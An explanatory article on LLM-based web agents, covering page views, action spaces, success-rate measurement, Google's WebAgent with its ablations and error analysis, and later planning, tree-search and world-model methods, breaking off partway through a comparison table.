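# Web agents that plan, retrieve and write programs, and how their success rates compare with human performance

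## What a web agent is and how its tasks are set

A web agent is a computer system, built on a large language model, that carries out a written instruction by operating a web browser. The instruction might be to list flats to rent or to stop promotional emails. The system opens pages, clicks buttons, fills in forms and reports back. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which only answers in words, it can also make changes, such as booking something or sending a message. The language model chooses each action. The software around it, which researchers call a scaffold or harness, shows the model the page, carries out the chosen action and keeps the history.

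By late 2026, several of the largest AI companies offer a web agent. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) lists Comet (from the search company Perplexity), Claude in Chrome and Gemini in Chrome. *FP-Agent* (2026) adds products from OpenAI and Meta and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern. *ChatGPT can now do more in Google Chrome* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that ChatGPT can fill in forms and compare sofa listings across a user's open tabs. The first large study of what people do with such agents, *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), covers only Comet and was written partly by Perplexity staff. It sorted the requests of 100,000 users of Comet's agent and found that 36% were for productivity (documents, email, accounts), 21% for learning, 16% for media and 10% for shopping. A little over half of all requests were for personal use.

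Developers usually report how often their web agent completes its tasks, and many compare that rate with a person's. Interpreting the rate requires some knowledge of how the agent works.

### One request, step by step

*A Real-World WebAgent with Planning, Long Context Understanding, and Program Synthesis* (Gur, Furuta and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who wants a home in New York with two bedrooms, at least two bathrooms and a maximum price of $7,500. WebAgent breaks the request into sub-instructions, or small steps in plain language. These include going to the real-estate site, typing "new york" into the search box, clicking search, then clicking price, clicking the maximum-rent field and typing 7500.

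The page changes between those steps, so the agent works in a loop. The scaffold gives the model a reading of the current page, called the observation, along with the request and some record of what has happened so far. The model picks an action, and the scaffold performs it in the browser and takes a new reading. After the click on "price", for instance, the new observation should contain a field for the maximum rent. If it doesn't, the model can try another route. Yang and colleagues describe the same cycle as thinking, acting and observing.

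An observation usually includes more than the page. BrowserGym, a common software framework for testing web agents described in *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024), also gives the agent the list of open tabs and any error from its last action. In one example, an agent tries to click Google's search button while the auto-complete menu is covering it. The click fails, and the next observation includes the error message.

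The scaffold determines how much of the run's history the model sees. Because pages are long, few scaffolds keep all of them in the model's context. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) gives the model the latest page and its own earlier responses. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives it the latest page and a log of the last eight steps. In both setups, an agent that read a flat's rent three pages ago no longer has the figure unless it wrote it down. The run ends when the model marks the task as finished or impossible, or when it reaches a step limit. BrowserGym's suggested limits for multi-step tasks range from 10 to 50 steps.

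Researchers model this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step *t* the website is in some state *s_t*, which includes everything in its database and whether each menu is open or shut. The agent receives only an observation *o_t* derived from *s_t*. It chooses an action *a_t* based on *o_t* and the history, and the action moves the site to a new state *s_(t+1)*. In TimeWarp the reward comes only at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The rental case is partially observable because the matching homes are in the site's database from the beginning, but the agent cannot see which they are until it has set the right filters.

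### What the model sees

Agents mostly use views of the page that exist for other purposes. As Iqbal points out, the DOM is for scripts, the accessibility tree is for assistive technology and the screenshot is for people.

HTML is the text a website sends to the browser, with tags that mark each link, field and heading. The browser turns it into the DOM (document object model), a tree of those elements that scripts on the page can then change. A scaffold can convert this tree back into text for the model, which gives the most complete written description of the page but also the longest.

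The accessibility tree is the simplified outline of a page that screen readers use to read it aloud to blind users. It keeps each element's role and name and drops most of the rest. In an example from Ishmam and Marino, a link that appears in the HTML as `<a bid="7" href="/" visible="">HomePage</a>` becomes `[7] link 'HomePage', clickable, visible`. BrowserGym adds the label 7 so that the model can refer to the element. Iqbal notes that the tree omits hidden form fields, even though the browser submits them with the form.

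A screenshot shows what neither text conveys well, such as colours, pictures and which element covers which. Annotators for Ishmam and Marino judged visual content necessary or helpful for 59 of 231 tasks, about a quarter, on an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop. Many scaffolds combine the views. One popular combination, set-of-marks, is a screenshot on which the scaffold has drawn numbered boxes around the elements the agent can use.

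How an agent views a page and points to elements can greatly affect its success rate. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,910 short tasks, each built around one interface component such as a date picker or a slider. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini completed 83.1% of them when it received the accessibility tree along with a screenshot and could name elements by their labels. In the same scaffold, it completed 48.9% when it received only the screenshot and had to point by coordinates. Both the view and the way of pointing changed, so we can't tell which caused the drop. The stronger GPT-5.4 showed no such drop, scoring 81.5% with the tree and 83.8% without it.

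Wei and colleagues found no single best view. They ran six variants on copies of a classified-ads site and a forum, with three open-weight models, two of them small. Nearly every variant solved some task that all the others missed. A labelled screenshot with text led on the classified ads by 8 to 10 percentage points, while text alone led by about 5 points on one of the two sets of forum tasks. When they reran the same variant with the largest model, the outcome changed on 12% to 14% of tasks, so part of this variety is noise. The agents were also weak. Their best single view solved between 2% and 36% of the tasks, depending on the site and the model, so the pattern may not hold for the strongest systems of 2026.

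### What the model can do

An agent can also act in three ways. The scaffold can offer a fixed list of actions, from which the model picks one and fills in the details. TimeWarp's list has eleven actions: scroll, fill a field, click an element, press a key, go back, go to an address, open a tab, close a tab, switch tabs, send the user a message, and report that the task cannot be done. The model can instead point to a place on the screen by its coordinates. Or it can write a short program, which the scaffold runs through a browser-automation library, usually Selenium or Playwright.

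Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues show the same click, on a forum post's upvote button, in all three forms. The fixed-list version is `click("169")`, where 169 is the button's label. The coordinate version is `mouse_click(x=121, y=197)`. The code version is a few lines of Playwright that find the form containing the text "17705" and click the first button inside it.

Choosing actions from a fixed list and writing code are more alike than they look, because BrowserGym translates every action on its list into Playwright code before running it. The difference is who writes the code. A model that writes its own can do anything the library can do, including things the list's designers did not think of. However, it also needs to understand some of the page's HTML, and the person running the agent has to accept running code that nobody has checked. A fixed list limits what the model can do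 but gives that person more control.

In the runs of Wei and colleagues, clicks by coordinates succeeded far less often than clicks by label. But labels are also fragile. In the accessibility tree they used, the browser assigns new numbers each time the page is read, and when the researchers shuffled only those numbers, the models chose a different element on 12.5% to 20% of steps. Current systems often support both methods. The web agent in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) can identify an element by its reference from the latest page reading or by coordinates measured from the top-left corner of the visible area.

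### Why real websites are harder

Much early work on web agents used simulated pages, small artificial ones with a handful of buttons. Gur and colleagues compared the length of these pages with that of real ones in tokens, the chunks of text (a word or part of one) that a language model reads. A simulated page averaged about 500 tokens of HTML, while pages on real websites came to between 7,000 and 14,000, even after the researchers had removed scripts and other irrelevant tags. Most language models of the time could not take in a page that long.

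Models' context windows have since become much larger, but unstripped pages can still exceed them. By the end of 2024, when most modern models could take in more than 100,000 tokens, Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues found accessibility trees longer than that and raw HTML of over a million tokens. A person or a program therefore still has to choose which part of the page the model reads.

The other difficulty that Gur and colleagues stress is that nobody can fix the list of actions in advance. TimeWarp uses only eleven, since general actions such as clicking and typing work on every site, but the elements they act on differ from site to site. The designer of a simulator knows each element that the agent might need. An unfamiliar property site may have a slider for the rent, a menu that opens another menu, or a panel that scrolls separately from the rest of the page. WebAgent handles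 such elements by writing code for each step, and one of its sample programs scrolls a "housing type" panel down by 200 pixels. BrowserGym instead labels the elements anew on each page.

Real pages also keep changing. Ishmam and Marino rebuilt their three sites in six designs, most modelled on different eras of the web, with the same content. The shop's pages averaged from 4.4 to 34.7 elements that an agent could operate, depending on the design. In the modern version of the news site, a visitor has to click an icon before typing in the search box, which often caused agents to make errors.

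### Success rate

The standard measure of a web agent is its success rate:

**success rate = number of tasks fully completed ÷ number of tasks attempted**

An agent succeeds only if it meets every condition of a task. Gur and colleagues describe a request with five conditions: an apartment, for corporate housing, with a studio bedroom, at least one bathroom, in Oroville, California. An agent that meets three of them gets a partial score of 60 out of 100, but only a score of 100 counts as a success. Many benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them) record no partial score, so an agent that fails at the last click gets the same result as one that never starts. Wei and colleagues checked 7,686 scored runs and found only two values, pass and fail.

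Requiring every critical interaction to be right makes long tasks much harder than their individual steps. Suppose a task has five critical interactions and the agent gets each right 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, as Guan and colleagues assume for this calculation, the agent completes the task about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). An agent can therefore have a low success rate even when it gets most steps right.

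The number of tasks also affects how precisely a success rate is measured. The standard error, which estimates how much the measured rate would vary with the choice of tasks, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), where *p* is the success rate and *N* the number of tasks. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues measured 36.2% for one model on a benchmark of 812 tasks, with a standard error of 1.7 points. Gur and colleagues used 20 tasks per website, for which the formula gives about 11 points when the success rate is near one half. A 10-point gap between two agents is therefore weak evidence of a real difference on 20 tasks but strong evidence on 812.

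### Recorded, copied and live websites

Benchmarks for web agents differ most in where the pages come from, and each source gives something up.

An offline benchmark such as Mind2Web contains recorded web pages and the action a person took on each, and scores the model on whether it picks the same action. Anyone can repeat the test exactly, but the agent's actions have no effect, and a sensible route that differs from the recorded one counts as a mistake.

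A self-hosted benchmark runs working pages on the researchers' own machines. MiniWoB++ uses simulated pages, while WebArena uses copies of whole sites, such as a shop and a forum. The agent's actions change these pages, and the researchers can reset them afterwards. Such benchmarks are narrower and tidier than the real web. A full copy takes a lot of storage (89 gigabytes for WebArena's Wikipedia), so there are only a few, and Iqbal notes that they lack the live advertisements, payment forms and other outside content that fill real pages.

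A live benchmark such as WebVoyager tests the agent on real websites, which makes the results harder to repeat. A site's layout or the right answer may change between tests, and the same page can look different from another country. Some sites also try to block programs with CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from programs) and limits on how often one visitor can make requests. When an agent fails on such a site, it may have misunderstood the task or been blocked.

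## WebAgent: one system that plans, retrieves and writes code

Gur and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Tokyo built WebAgent in 2023 to handle real websites, whose pages were too long for most models of the time and whose elements nobody could list in advance. Google has since moved on to other models, but WebAgent is still a good system to study first because its planning, page retrieval and program writing are separate enough that the researchers could remove one part and count how many more tasks failed.

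WebAgent combines two language models. HTML-T5, which the researchers trained specifically on web pages, does the planning and page retrieval. Its largest version has 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Flan-U-PaLM, a general-purpose Google model with 540 billion parameters, writes the code.

### One cycle of a rental search

Take again the search for a two-bedroom home in New York. HTML-T5's first sub-instruction is simply to go to the real-estate site, and Flan-U-PaLM writes a program that opens it. From then on, each cycle has the same steps:

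1. HTML-T5 receives the user's instruction, the list of its own earlier sub-instructions and the raw HTML of the current page.
2. It outputs the next sub-instruction, together with the reference numbers of the elements that matter for it.
3. The scaffold uses those numbers to cut the matching snippets out of the HTML.
4. Flan-U-PaLM receives the sub-instruction, the snippets and a few general examples of code (for ticking a box, typing into a field, scrolling and so on), and writes a short Python program.
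5. The scaffold runs the program through Selenium and reads the new page.

Once the agent has clicked the maximum-rent field, for instance, HTML-T5 outputs "type in 7500 into max rent" and the number of that field. What remains for Flan-U-PaLM is a small piece of coding. For the same kind of step in a search for homes in Walnut Creek, California, it wrote this line:

```
driver.find_element(By.CSS_SELECTOR, '[data-ref="175"]').send_keys("walnut creek, ca")
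```

Here `driver` is the browser that Selenium controls. `find_element` looks for one element on the page, and `By.CSS_SELECTOR` makes it search by matching a pattern against the HTML. The pattern `[data-ref="175"]` matches the element with reference number 175, and `send_keys` types the text into it. The program's previous line empties the field. The New York step would need only a different reference number and "7500" as the text.

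The cycle repeats until HTML-T5 outputs a special sub-instruction that marks the end, or until the run reaches its maximum number of cycles.

This division of labour keeps each model's task small. HTML-T5 reads the whole page but writes only a phrase and some numbers, while Flan-U-PaLM writes code but reads only a snippet. But neither model can easily catch the other's mistakes. Flan-U-PaLM does not receive the user's request, so if HTML-T5's sub-instruction specifies three bedrooms instead of two, the code will select three. HTML-T5's history lists the sub-instructions but not their outcomes, so a failed click looks the same there as a successful one, and HTML-T5 can detect the failure only from the page itself. Gur and colleagues thought it would be hard to feed code errors back to a model as large as Flan-U-PaLM, and left that to later work.

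### How HTML-T5 reads a long page

HTML-T5 has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. Long pages are difficult because of the encoder's attention, the operation that uses other tokens to interpret each token in context. Ordinary full attention compares every token with every other token, so doubling the length of a page quadruples the computation.

The researchers used a form of attention that needs less computation, taken from *LongT5* (Guo, Ainslie and colleagues, 2021), an earlier Google model for long texts. It combines local and global attention. In local attention, each token attends only to the 127 tokens on either side of it. For global attention, the model divides the page into blocks of 16 tokens, adds up the numerical representations of the tokens in each block, and rescales the sum into one "global token". Every token on the page can attend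 to all the global tokens, which the model rebuilds in each layer and then discards.

The saving is easy to work out. For a page of *l* tokens, a local radius *r* and blocks of *k* tokens, the number of comparisons is about

***l* × (2*r* + *l*/*k*)**

instead of *l*². On a page of 16,000 tokens, full attention needs 256 million comparisons. With *r* = 127 and *k* = 16, the cheaper arrangement needs about 20 million, or a thirteenth as many. HTML-T5 could take in about 16,000 tokens in its later training, enough for an average page from the real sites that the researchers had measured.

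Gur and colleagues also made this choice because HTML is a tree. A button and its attributes are usually within a few tokens of each other, so local attention can connect them. The form that contains the button may begin hundreds of tokens earlier, and global tokens can carry information about the form across that distance.

The evidence for this comes from MiniWoB++, a set of small simulated pages. After training on the same 12,000 demonstrations, a standard T5 model with full attention completed 35.3% of tasks, LongT5 with only local attention completed 44.0%, and LongT5 with both local and global attention completed 53.6%. Pages this short fit easily into full attention, so the gain cannot come from reading longer pages, but it may well come from the match with the HTML tree. LongT5 and the standard model had also been trained differently beforehand, so the 9-point gain from full to local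 attention could reflect the training as well as the attention. The further gain from adding global attention is cleaner evidence because it compares two versions of LongT5.

### Learning HTML by filling in gaps

HTML-T5 was trained on HTML before it was trained to plan. This first stage used a common method for language models, which hides some stretches of a text, called spans, and trains the model to restore them from the rest. The standard setting hides about 15% of the tokens, in spans averaging 3 tokens.

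Spans that short work well on prose, where three tokens may hold a noun and a verb. In HTML they often cover only `</`, `id=` or `">`, which a model can restore from syntax rules without learning anything about the page's purpose. A longer span may cover `<form class="` or `type="submit">`, and to restore it, the model has to infer from the surrounding code that the element is a form or a submit button.

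HTML-T5 therefore trained on a mixture of spans averaging 8 tokens and spans averaging 64, with 15% of the text still hidden. Mixing span lengths came from *UL2* (2022), which combined seven ways of hiding text. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) describes similar extra training for U-PaLM, the predecessor of Flan-U-PaLM, on a mixture of short spans, long spans and texts to continue from their beginning.

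For training data, the researchers took 100 archive files from the April 2019 edition of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. They looked for labels that HTML explicitly ties to an input field, such as the words "Max rent" beside a box, and extracted only the part of the HTML tree around each one. This produced 3.41 million examples, averaging about 1,000 tokens each, that connect text to form fields. An agent has to make the same connection to find the right box for "7500".

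They then compared several mixtures of span lengths on the smallest version of the model (220 million parameters). The first column of results gives how often the model predicted the next sub-instruction exactly in recorded runs on the rental site, and the second gives its success rate on MiniWoB++.

| Average span lengths (tokens) | Next sub-instruction correct, rental site | Success rate, MiniWoB++ |
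|---|---|---|
| No training on HTML | 78.1% | 53.8% |
| 3, 8, 64, plus continuing a text | 80.6% | 55.2% |
| 3, 8, 64 | 80.6% | 55.4% |
| **8, 64** | **82.5%** | **57.0%** |
| 8, 32, 64 | 82.2% | 55.6% |
| 8, 64, 96 | 81.3% | 53.6% |
| 16, 64 | 80.0% | 55.2% |

The chosen mixture scores highest in both columns, and dropping the 3-token spans helps a little, as the argument about punctuation predicts. I would not rely on the smaller differences, though. The rental column is based on about 13 held-out runs of some 20 steps each, so 2 points is about five steps. The researchers also reported the best accuracy each model reached on those runs, so all the figures are somewhat inflated.

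Training on ordinary text mattered more to HTML-T5's performance than training on HTML. The researchers built it from a LongT5 model that had already trained on ordinary text by restoring whole missing sentences. When they skipped that stage and trained only on HTML, accuracy on the rental site fell from 82.5% to 67.1%, well below that of the model that had never trained on HTML. This is perhaps unsurprising, since half of HTML-T5's job is to understand the user's request.

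### Training examples without human annotators

A model that knows HTML still doesn't know how to break a rental search into steps. People can show it, but Gur and colleagues considered it impractical to have them write out every sub-instruction, mark every relevant element and supply every program. They devised a mostly automatic substitute called self-experience supervision:

- **Templates.** The researchers wrote instruction templates with blanks. One for a map website asks for the way from a start to a goal by the *n*-th option for some means of transport. A program fills in the blanks at random from prepared lists.
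- **Rule-based plans.** A hand-written parser splits each instruction into sub-instructions, and text-matching rules find the reference numbers of the elements they need.
- **Model-written code.** Flan-U-PaLM writes a program for each sub-instruction, and Selenium runs it on the real website.
- **Filtering.** The researchers discard runs with obvious failures, such as a program that crashed, an element that the rules could not find or a web address that began wrongly.

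This produced 260 training runs (episodes) on a real-estate site, 230 on a social-media site and 410 on a map site. The researchers then fine-tuned HTML-T5 on these episodes, training it further to produce the recorded sub-instructions and reference numbers. They did not change Flan-U-PaLM's parameters.

The filter does not check whether a run completed its task, because nobody had an automatic way to judge that on a real site. A run could pass if it ended on a working page that listed the wrong homes. HTML-T5 may have learned mistakes from some of the 900 runs.

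The name "self-experience" is also slightly generous. A language model wrote the code in these runs, but the plans came from rules that people had written for these particular sites, and HTML-T5 learned planning largely by imitating those rules. It could add flexibility, because a trained model may handle a page or wording that the rules do not cover.

### The test on three websites

The researchers tested WebAgent with 20 instructions on each of the same three sites, whose names they withheld. A person supervised the runs in case the agent did something undesirable, and the researchers limited how often it contacted the servers.

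The tasks differ by site. A rental search takes about 20 steps, most of them filling in one complicated form. A social-media task, such as finding the newest thread with a given tag in a given community, takes about 10 steps, but the agent has to go through at least four pages and pick the right link on each. The map tasks are the easiest, with short plans and few page changes.

Each run also received a score for the share of requested attributes it met, and only a score of 100 counted as a success.

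To measure what each part contributed, Gur and colleagues tested three reduced versions of the system (an ablation). In versions without HTML-T5's planning, Flan-U-PaLM wrote the whole plan before seeing the pages (open-loop planning). In versions without HTML-T5's retrieval, text-matching rules picked out the elements. The table gives success rates, with average scores in brackets.

| Version | Real estate | Social media | Map |
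|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-U-PaLM alone | 10% (55.3) | 20% (25.0) | 10% (51.3) |
| With HTML-T5's planning only | 50% (79.5) | 20% (38.3) | 30% (73.8) |
| With HTML-T5's retrieval only | 0% (45.7) | 25% (62.1) | 15% (46.3) |
| Full WebAgent | 65% (87.6) | 70% (85.8) | 80% (93.8) |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of "over 50%", measured in percentage points. The full system outperforms Flan-U-PaLM alone by 55, 50 and 70 points.

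Together, HTML-T5's planning and retrieval added far more completed tasks than the sum of their separate gains. Flan-U-PaLM alone completed 8 of 60 tasks. Adding only planning raised this to 20, adding only retrieval left it at 8, and adding both raised it to 43. Retrieving the right elements doesn't help if the plan is bad, and even a correct plan helps little if the code receives the wrong elements. Retrieval alone may also have failed to help because HTML-T5 had learned to find elements for sub-instructions worded like those of the rule-based parser, and in that version it had to work with Flan-U-PaLM's wording.

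The scores also measure partial progress, which the success rate leaves out. On the rental site, Flan-U-PaLM alone met over half of the requested attributes on average but fully completed only 2 of the 20 searches.

### Where the runs went wrong

The researchers sorted the errors in failed runs into three types. In a planning error, the sub-instruction conflicts with the user's request. In a retrieval error, the system fails to pick out the elements needed for the sub-instruction. In a programming error, the code does not do what the sub-instruction and the snippet call for. The table gives the percentage shares in that order.

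| Version | Real estate | Social media | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-U-PaLM alone | 38 / 26 / 36 | 0 / 12 / 88 | 78 / 11 / 11 |
| With HTML-T5's planning only | 56 / 5 / 39 | 30 / 5 / 65 | 29 / 57 / 14 |
| With HTML-T5's retrieval only | 40 / 30 / 30 | 13 / 20 / 67 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Full WebAgent | 70 / 10 / 20 | 50 / 17 / 33 | 50 / 25 / 25 |

On the map site, most errors without HTML-T5's planning are in the plan, often because the agent confuses the starting point with the destination. With HTML-T5's planning but not its retrieval, most errors are in retrieval. On the social-media site, the three reduced versions fail mainly in the code, but the researchers trace many of these failures to an earlier stage. In these cases, a vague sub-instruction or a snippet with too many similar links leads the program to open the wrong page or click something that does not respond.

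In the full system, planning errors are the most common type on every site and make up 70% of errors on the rental site. Their share rose there because other errors fell more. The single model failed 18 rental searches and WebAgent failed 7. If we apply the percentages to those failures, planning errors fell from about seven to five, while programming errors fell from six or seven to one or two. HTML-T5 removed much of the trouble with code and elements, and the remaining errors came mostly from the difficulty of staying consistent over 20 steps. These counts are very small. WebAgent failed only four times on the map site, so "50%" there means two runs.

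### How far the ablation goes

The ablation gives good evidence that, on these three sites, trained planning combined with trained retrieval did far better than a much larger model alone. The gap of 43 tasks to 8 is too large to be due to chance, but with 20 tasks per site, some of the smaller gaps could be, such as 65% against 50% on the rental site.

The ablation gives weaker evidence about why performance improved. Gur and colleagues conclude that planning step by step with a fine-tuned specialist suits the web better than planning in advance with a general model. But replacing Flan-U-PaLM's planning with HTML-T5's changed three things at once: the new planner specialized in HTML, had trained on hundreds of runs on the same site, and saw the current page before choosing each step. Any one of these might account for most of the gain. The ablation does not include a version in which Flan-U-PaLM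 planned one step at a time with the page in view, which would have helped to separate their effects.

It also leaves out the hand-written rules. The parser that produced the training plans could presumably have planned the test tasks too, because the test instructions look much like filled-in templates, such as one asking for "the way from San Jose to Mountain View by 2nd Cycling". Testing the parser would have shown how much the trained planner added on these sites. It added little if the parser would have done about as well as HTML-T5, whereas a much worse result for the parser would have been strong evidence in the planner's favour.

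The test is also narrow. All the rental searches are for places in California, and three of the 20 social-media instructions ask, in slightly different words, for the newest thread in the same community. The 65%, 70% and 80% success rates are therefore for familiar kinds of request on familiar sites. The researchers cite HTML-T5's results on Mind2Web, a set of recorded tasks from 137 websites, as evidence that the method could work across the web, but there the model only had to choose the next action on a saved page.

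Gur and colleagues also report no human baseline. They assume that people can follow such instructions effortlessly, which is probably true of finding a two-bedroom flat in Livermore, but they did not measure it. We therefore don't know how close WebAgent's 65% to 80% success rates come to human performance, since a person might also misread a filter or forget a condition now and then.

A smaller experiment helps show whether the system needs both models. On WebSRC, a test with questions about saved web pages, Flan-U-PaLM alone gave exactly the right answer 40.0% of the time, the largest HTML-T5 alone 74.7%, and the two together 75.5%. A looser measure, which gives credit for partly correct answers, rose more, from 78.7 for HTML-T5 alone to 85.8 for the pair. HTML-T5, the smaller, specialized model, therefore accounted for most of the pair's performance at reading pages.

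### What replaced its models

Any model that coded well enough could replace Flan-U-PaLM in WebAgent, and within a few years many models met that standard. When the researchers substituted OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on the map site, the success rate was still 80%. A Google model with 62 billion parameters reached 60%, and one with 8 billion could not write working programs.

Some of the same researchers retrained HTML-T5 on a better-balanced set of demonstrations and named the new model HTML-T5++. In *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web*, Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues (2023) found that it completed 95.2% of tasks on simulated pages but only 61.5% when tasks were joined together.

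Google's later agents have a different design. The model in Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) receives the user's request, a screenshot and a list of recent actions, and responds with an action such as clicking or typing. Like HTML-T5, it was a specialist model, but it worked alone and used screenshots instead of HTML. In June 2026, Quiros (2026) announced in *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* that Google had built the same ability into its general Flash model, so a separate specialist was no longer needed. By November, the Gemini app for Mac could operate apps and websites for its users, according to Friedman (2026) in *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac*.

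*Webwright*, by Lu, Xu and colleagues, describes a system from Microsoft Research and the University of Hong Kong that, like WebAgent, acts by writing code. One general model, GPT-5.4, does all three of WebAgent's jobs without a specialist planner. It plans the task, decides which parts of a page to inspect and writes the browser code. The system completed 86.7% of 300 tasks on live websites. This figure is not comparable with WebAgent's because the tasks differ and a language model did the grading. Unlike WebAgent, however, the system did not need several hundred practice runs on each site.

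## Planning: choosing the next step and recovering from mistakes

WebAgent's ablation could not separate the effect of training a planner from the effect of letting it see each page, but later experiments come closer to doing so. Other researchers have let agents try out or simulate several actions before choosing one, or have trained a single model to plan as it acts.

### Fixed and revised plans

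An open-loop planner works from the user's request, sometimes with a screenshot of the first page. It needs only one extra model call, but its plan can't include anything the agent finds out later. In *Plan-and-Act*, Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the example of a request to follow the top contributor to a project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The planner can't name that person because the agent hasn't yet opened the list of contributors. If a search returns nothing, an agent with a fixed plan may go on to the next step anyway.

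A closed-loop planner, such as HTML-T5, receives the current page before each step. In Plan-and-Act, the planner rewrites the whole remaining plan after every action, using the current page and its earlier plans. A second model, the executor, takes the plan and the page's HTML and outputs one action. For example, once a list of contributors is open, the planner can write the relevant person's name into the plan, which then also serves as the agent's memory.

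Both models were versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. To train the planner, the researchers used another model to infer, from each successful run, a plan that would have produced it. GPT-4o then wrote 15,000 more plans in the same style. The table gives success rates on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on self-hosted sites.

| Planner | Untrained executor | Trained executor |
|---|---|---|
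| None | 9.9% | 37.0% |
| Untrained, fixed plan | 14.2% | 23.6% |
| Trained, fixed plan | 29.6% | 43.6% |
| Trained, plan revised after each action | 44.2% | 53.9% |
| The same, with written reasoning first | not tested | 57.6% |

The untrained planner made the trained executor worse, probably because its plans did not fit the websites. Revising the plan raised the success rate by 10 points, or 17 tasks. This is better evidence for closed-loop planning than WebAgent's ablation because the planner was trained in both cases. However, the revising planner was also trained on examples of revision. Revision takes two model calls per action instead of one.

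Without such training, revision seems to help less. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) took 158 WebArena tasks that plain agents built on five models had failed in all 25 attempts. They gave three of those models either a fixed plan or a new plan at each step, with five runs per task. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 5.7% of the tasks at least once with a fixed plan and 9.5% with revised plans. It repeated its successes less often with revision, so its average success rates over all runs were closer, at about 3.0% and 3.7%. Agents that revised their plans often looped or marked a step as done too early.

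Zambrano and colleagues conclude that planning made unachievable tasks achievable, because 45 of the 158 were each solved by at least one of their set-ups. But they tried 39 set-ups five times each, so every task got 195 attempts with a plan and only 25 without one. With that many extra attempts, some of the 45 may have been solved by luck.

### Trying actions and going back

An agent that follows one path has to live with its mistakes. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, let it explore several paths in the browser and return to the best one:

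1. The model suggests an action 20 times for the current page, and the scaffold keeps the five most frequent suggestions.
2. The scaffold carries out each of the five and puts the resulting pages in a queue, ranked by the score of the page they came from.
3. GPT-4o looks at the screenshots leading to the first page in the queue and rates it 1 if the task is complete, 0.5 if the agent is on the right track and 0 otherwise. Its score is the average of 20 ratings.
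4. The search branches out again from that page, up to five actions deep. It stops when a score is high enough or when it has examined 20 pages, and the agent goes to the best page found.

In one task, the agent had to add two kinds of canned fruit from the same brand to a comparison list. Without search, it added the first, returned to the homepage and got lost. With search, it abandoned dead ends and found the second item.

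Search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena and from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, a set of 910 tasks on self-hosted sites that require looking at images. Search can need up to 20 times as many model calls. The gain depends heavily on how pages are scored. On a subset of 200 tasks, the agent completed 24.5% without search, 28.5% when GPT-4o rated each page once and 37.0% when it rated each page 20 times. The agent completed 43.5% when the benchmark's own checker scored the pages instead of GPT-4o.

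A more basic problem is that the method requires resetting the whole site, which researchers can do with their own copy of a shop but not with Amazon. The scaffold returns to an earlier page by resetting the site and repeating the actions that led there, because the browser's back button can lose typed text. The search also carries out candidate actions to evaluate their results, so if one of the five is to place an order, it places the order. Koh and colleagues suggest a classifier that blocks such actions, but the agent still couldn't undo any that the classifier missed.

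### Imagining the result first

WebDreamer avoids this problem by predicting what an action would do. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, have a language model propose candidate actions and discard the irrelevant ones. For each remaining action, the model describes in a few sentences how the page would change, then rates the imagined result on the same three-point scale that Koh and colleagues used. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated action. An agent looking for a disk in an online shop might compare clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into the search box.

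On 233 VisualWebArena tasks, WebDreamer gave most of the benefit of tree search in about a quarter of the time. All three agents in the table used GPT-4o.

| Agent | Success rate | Seconds per task: classified ads | Forum | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 17.6% | 68 | 84 | 88 |
| WebDreamer | 23.6% | 184 | 234 | 179 |
| Tree search | 26.2% | 749 | 972 | 786 |

WebDreamer also raised the success rate on live websites, from 26% to 37% on 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, though some of that gain could be due to chance. Imagining two or three steps ahead worked less well than imagining one, because the model began to propose using buttons that the predicted page didn't have. The imagined paths then all looked plausible, and the scores no longer distinguished between them.

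A test with newer models casts doubt on the method. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, rebuilt WebDreamer for 360 desktop tasks and ran it on Qwen3-VL-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. An agent whose judge chose among three candidate actions without predictions completed 47.4% of the tasks. With WebDreamer's one-step predictions, it completed 47.0%. The researchers then substituted perfect predictions, which they obtained by carrying out each action on a virtual machine, taking a screenshot and resetting. The agent completed 46.8% of the tasks with perfect predictions one step ahead and 50.6% with two. When the agent also had a tutorial for the task, even perfect predictions three steps ahead made no significant difference.

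Nguyen and colleagues had another model classify the faults in 2,116 runs that failed even though the agent had perfect foresight. The most common fault was misjudging whether the task was complete, followed by misjudging how much remained to do. This fits the large gain that Koh and colleagues got from a perfect checker. Prediction is of little use to an agent that cannot recognize progress. Gu and colleagues did find that prediction beat a judge alone, but with GPT-4o on shopping tasks, so whether prediction helps may depend on the model and the setting.

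### Do strong models still need a planner?

By 2026, a general model could write a sensible plan for most web tasks without special training, but it is less clear whether writing one helps the model. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 204 WebArena tasks. In the second row of the table, the model's plan was only part of its prompt, while in the rows below, the scaffold made the model work in the stated way.

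| Planning method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 45.5% | 33.2% | 31.8% |
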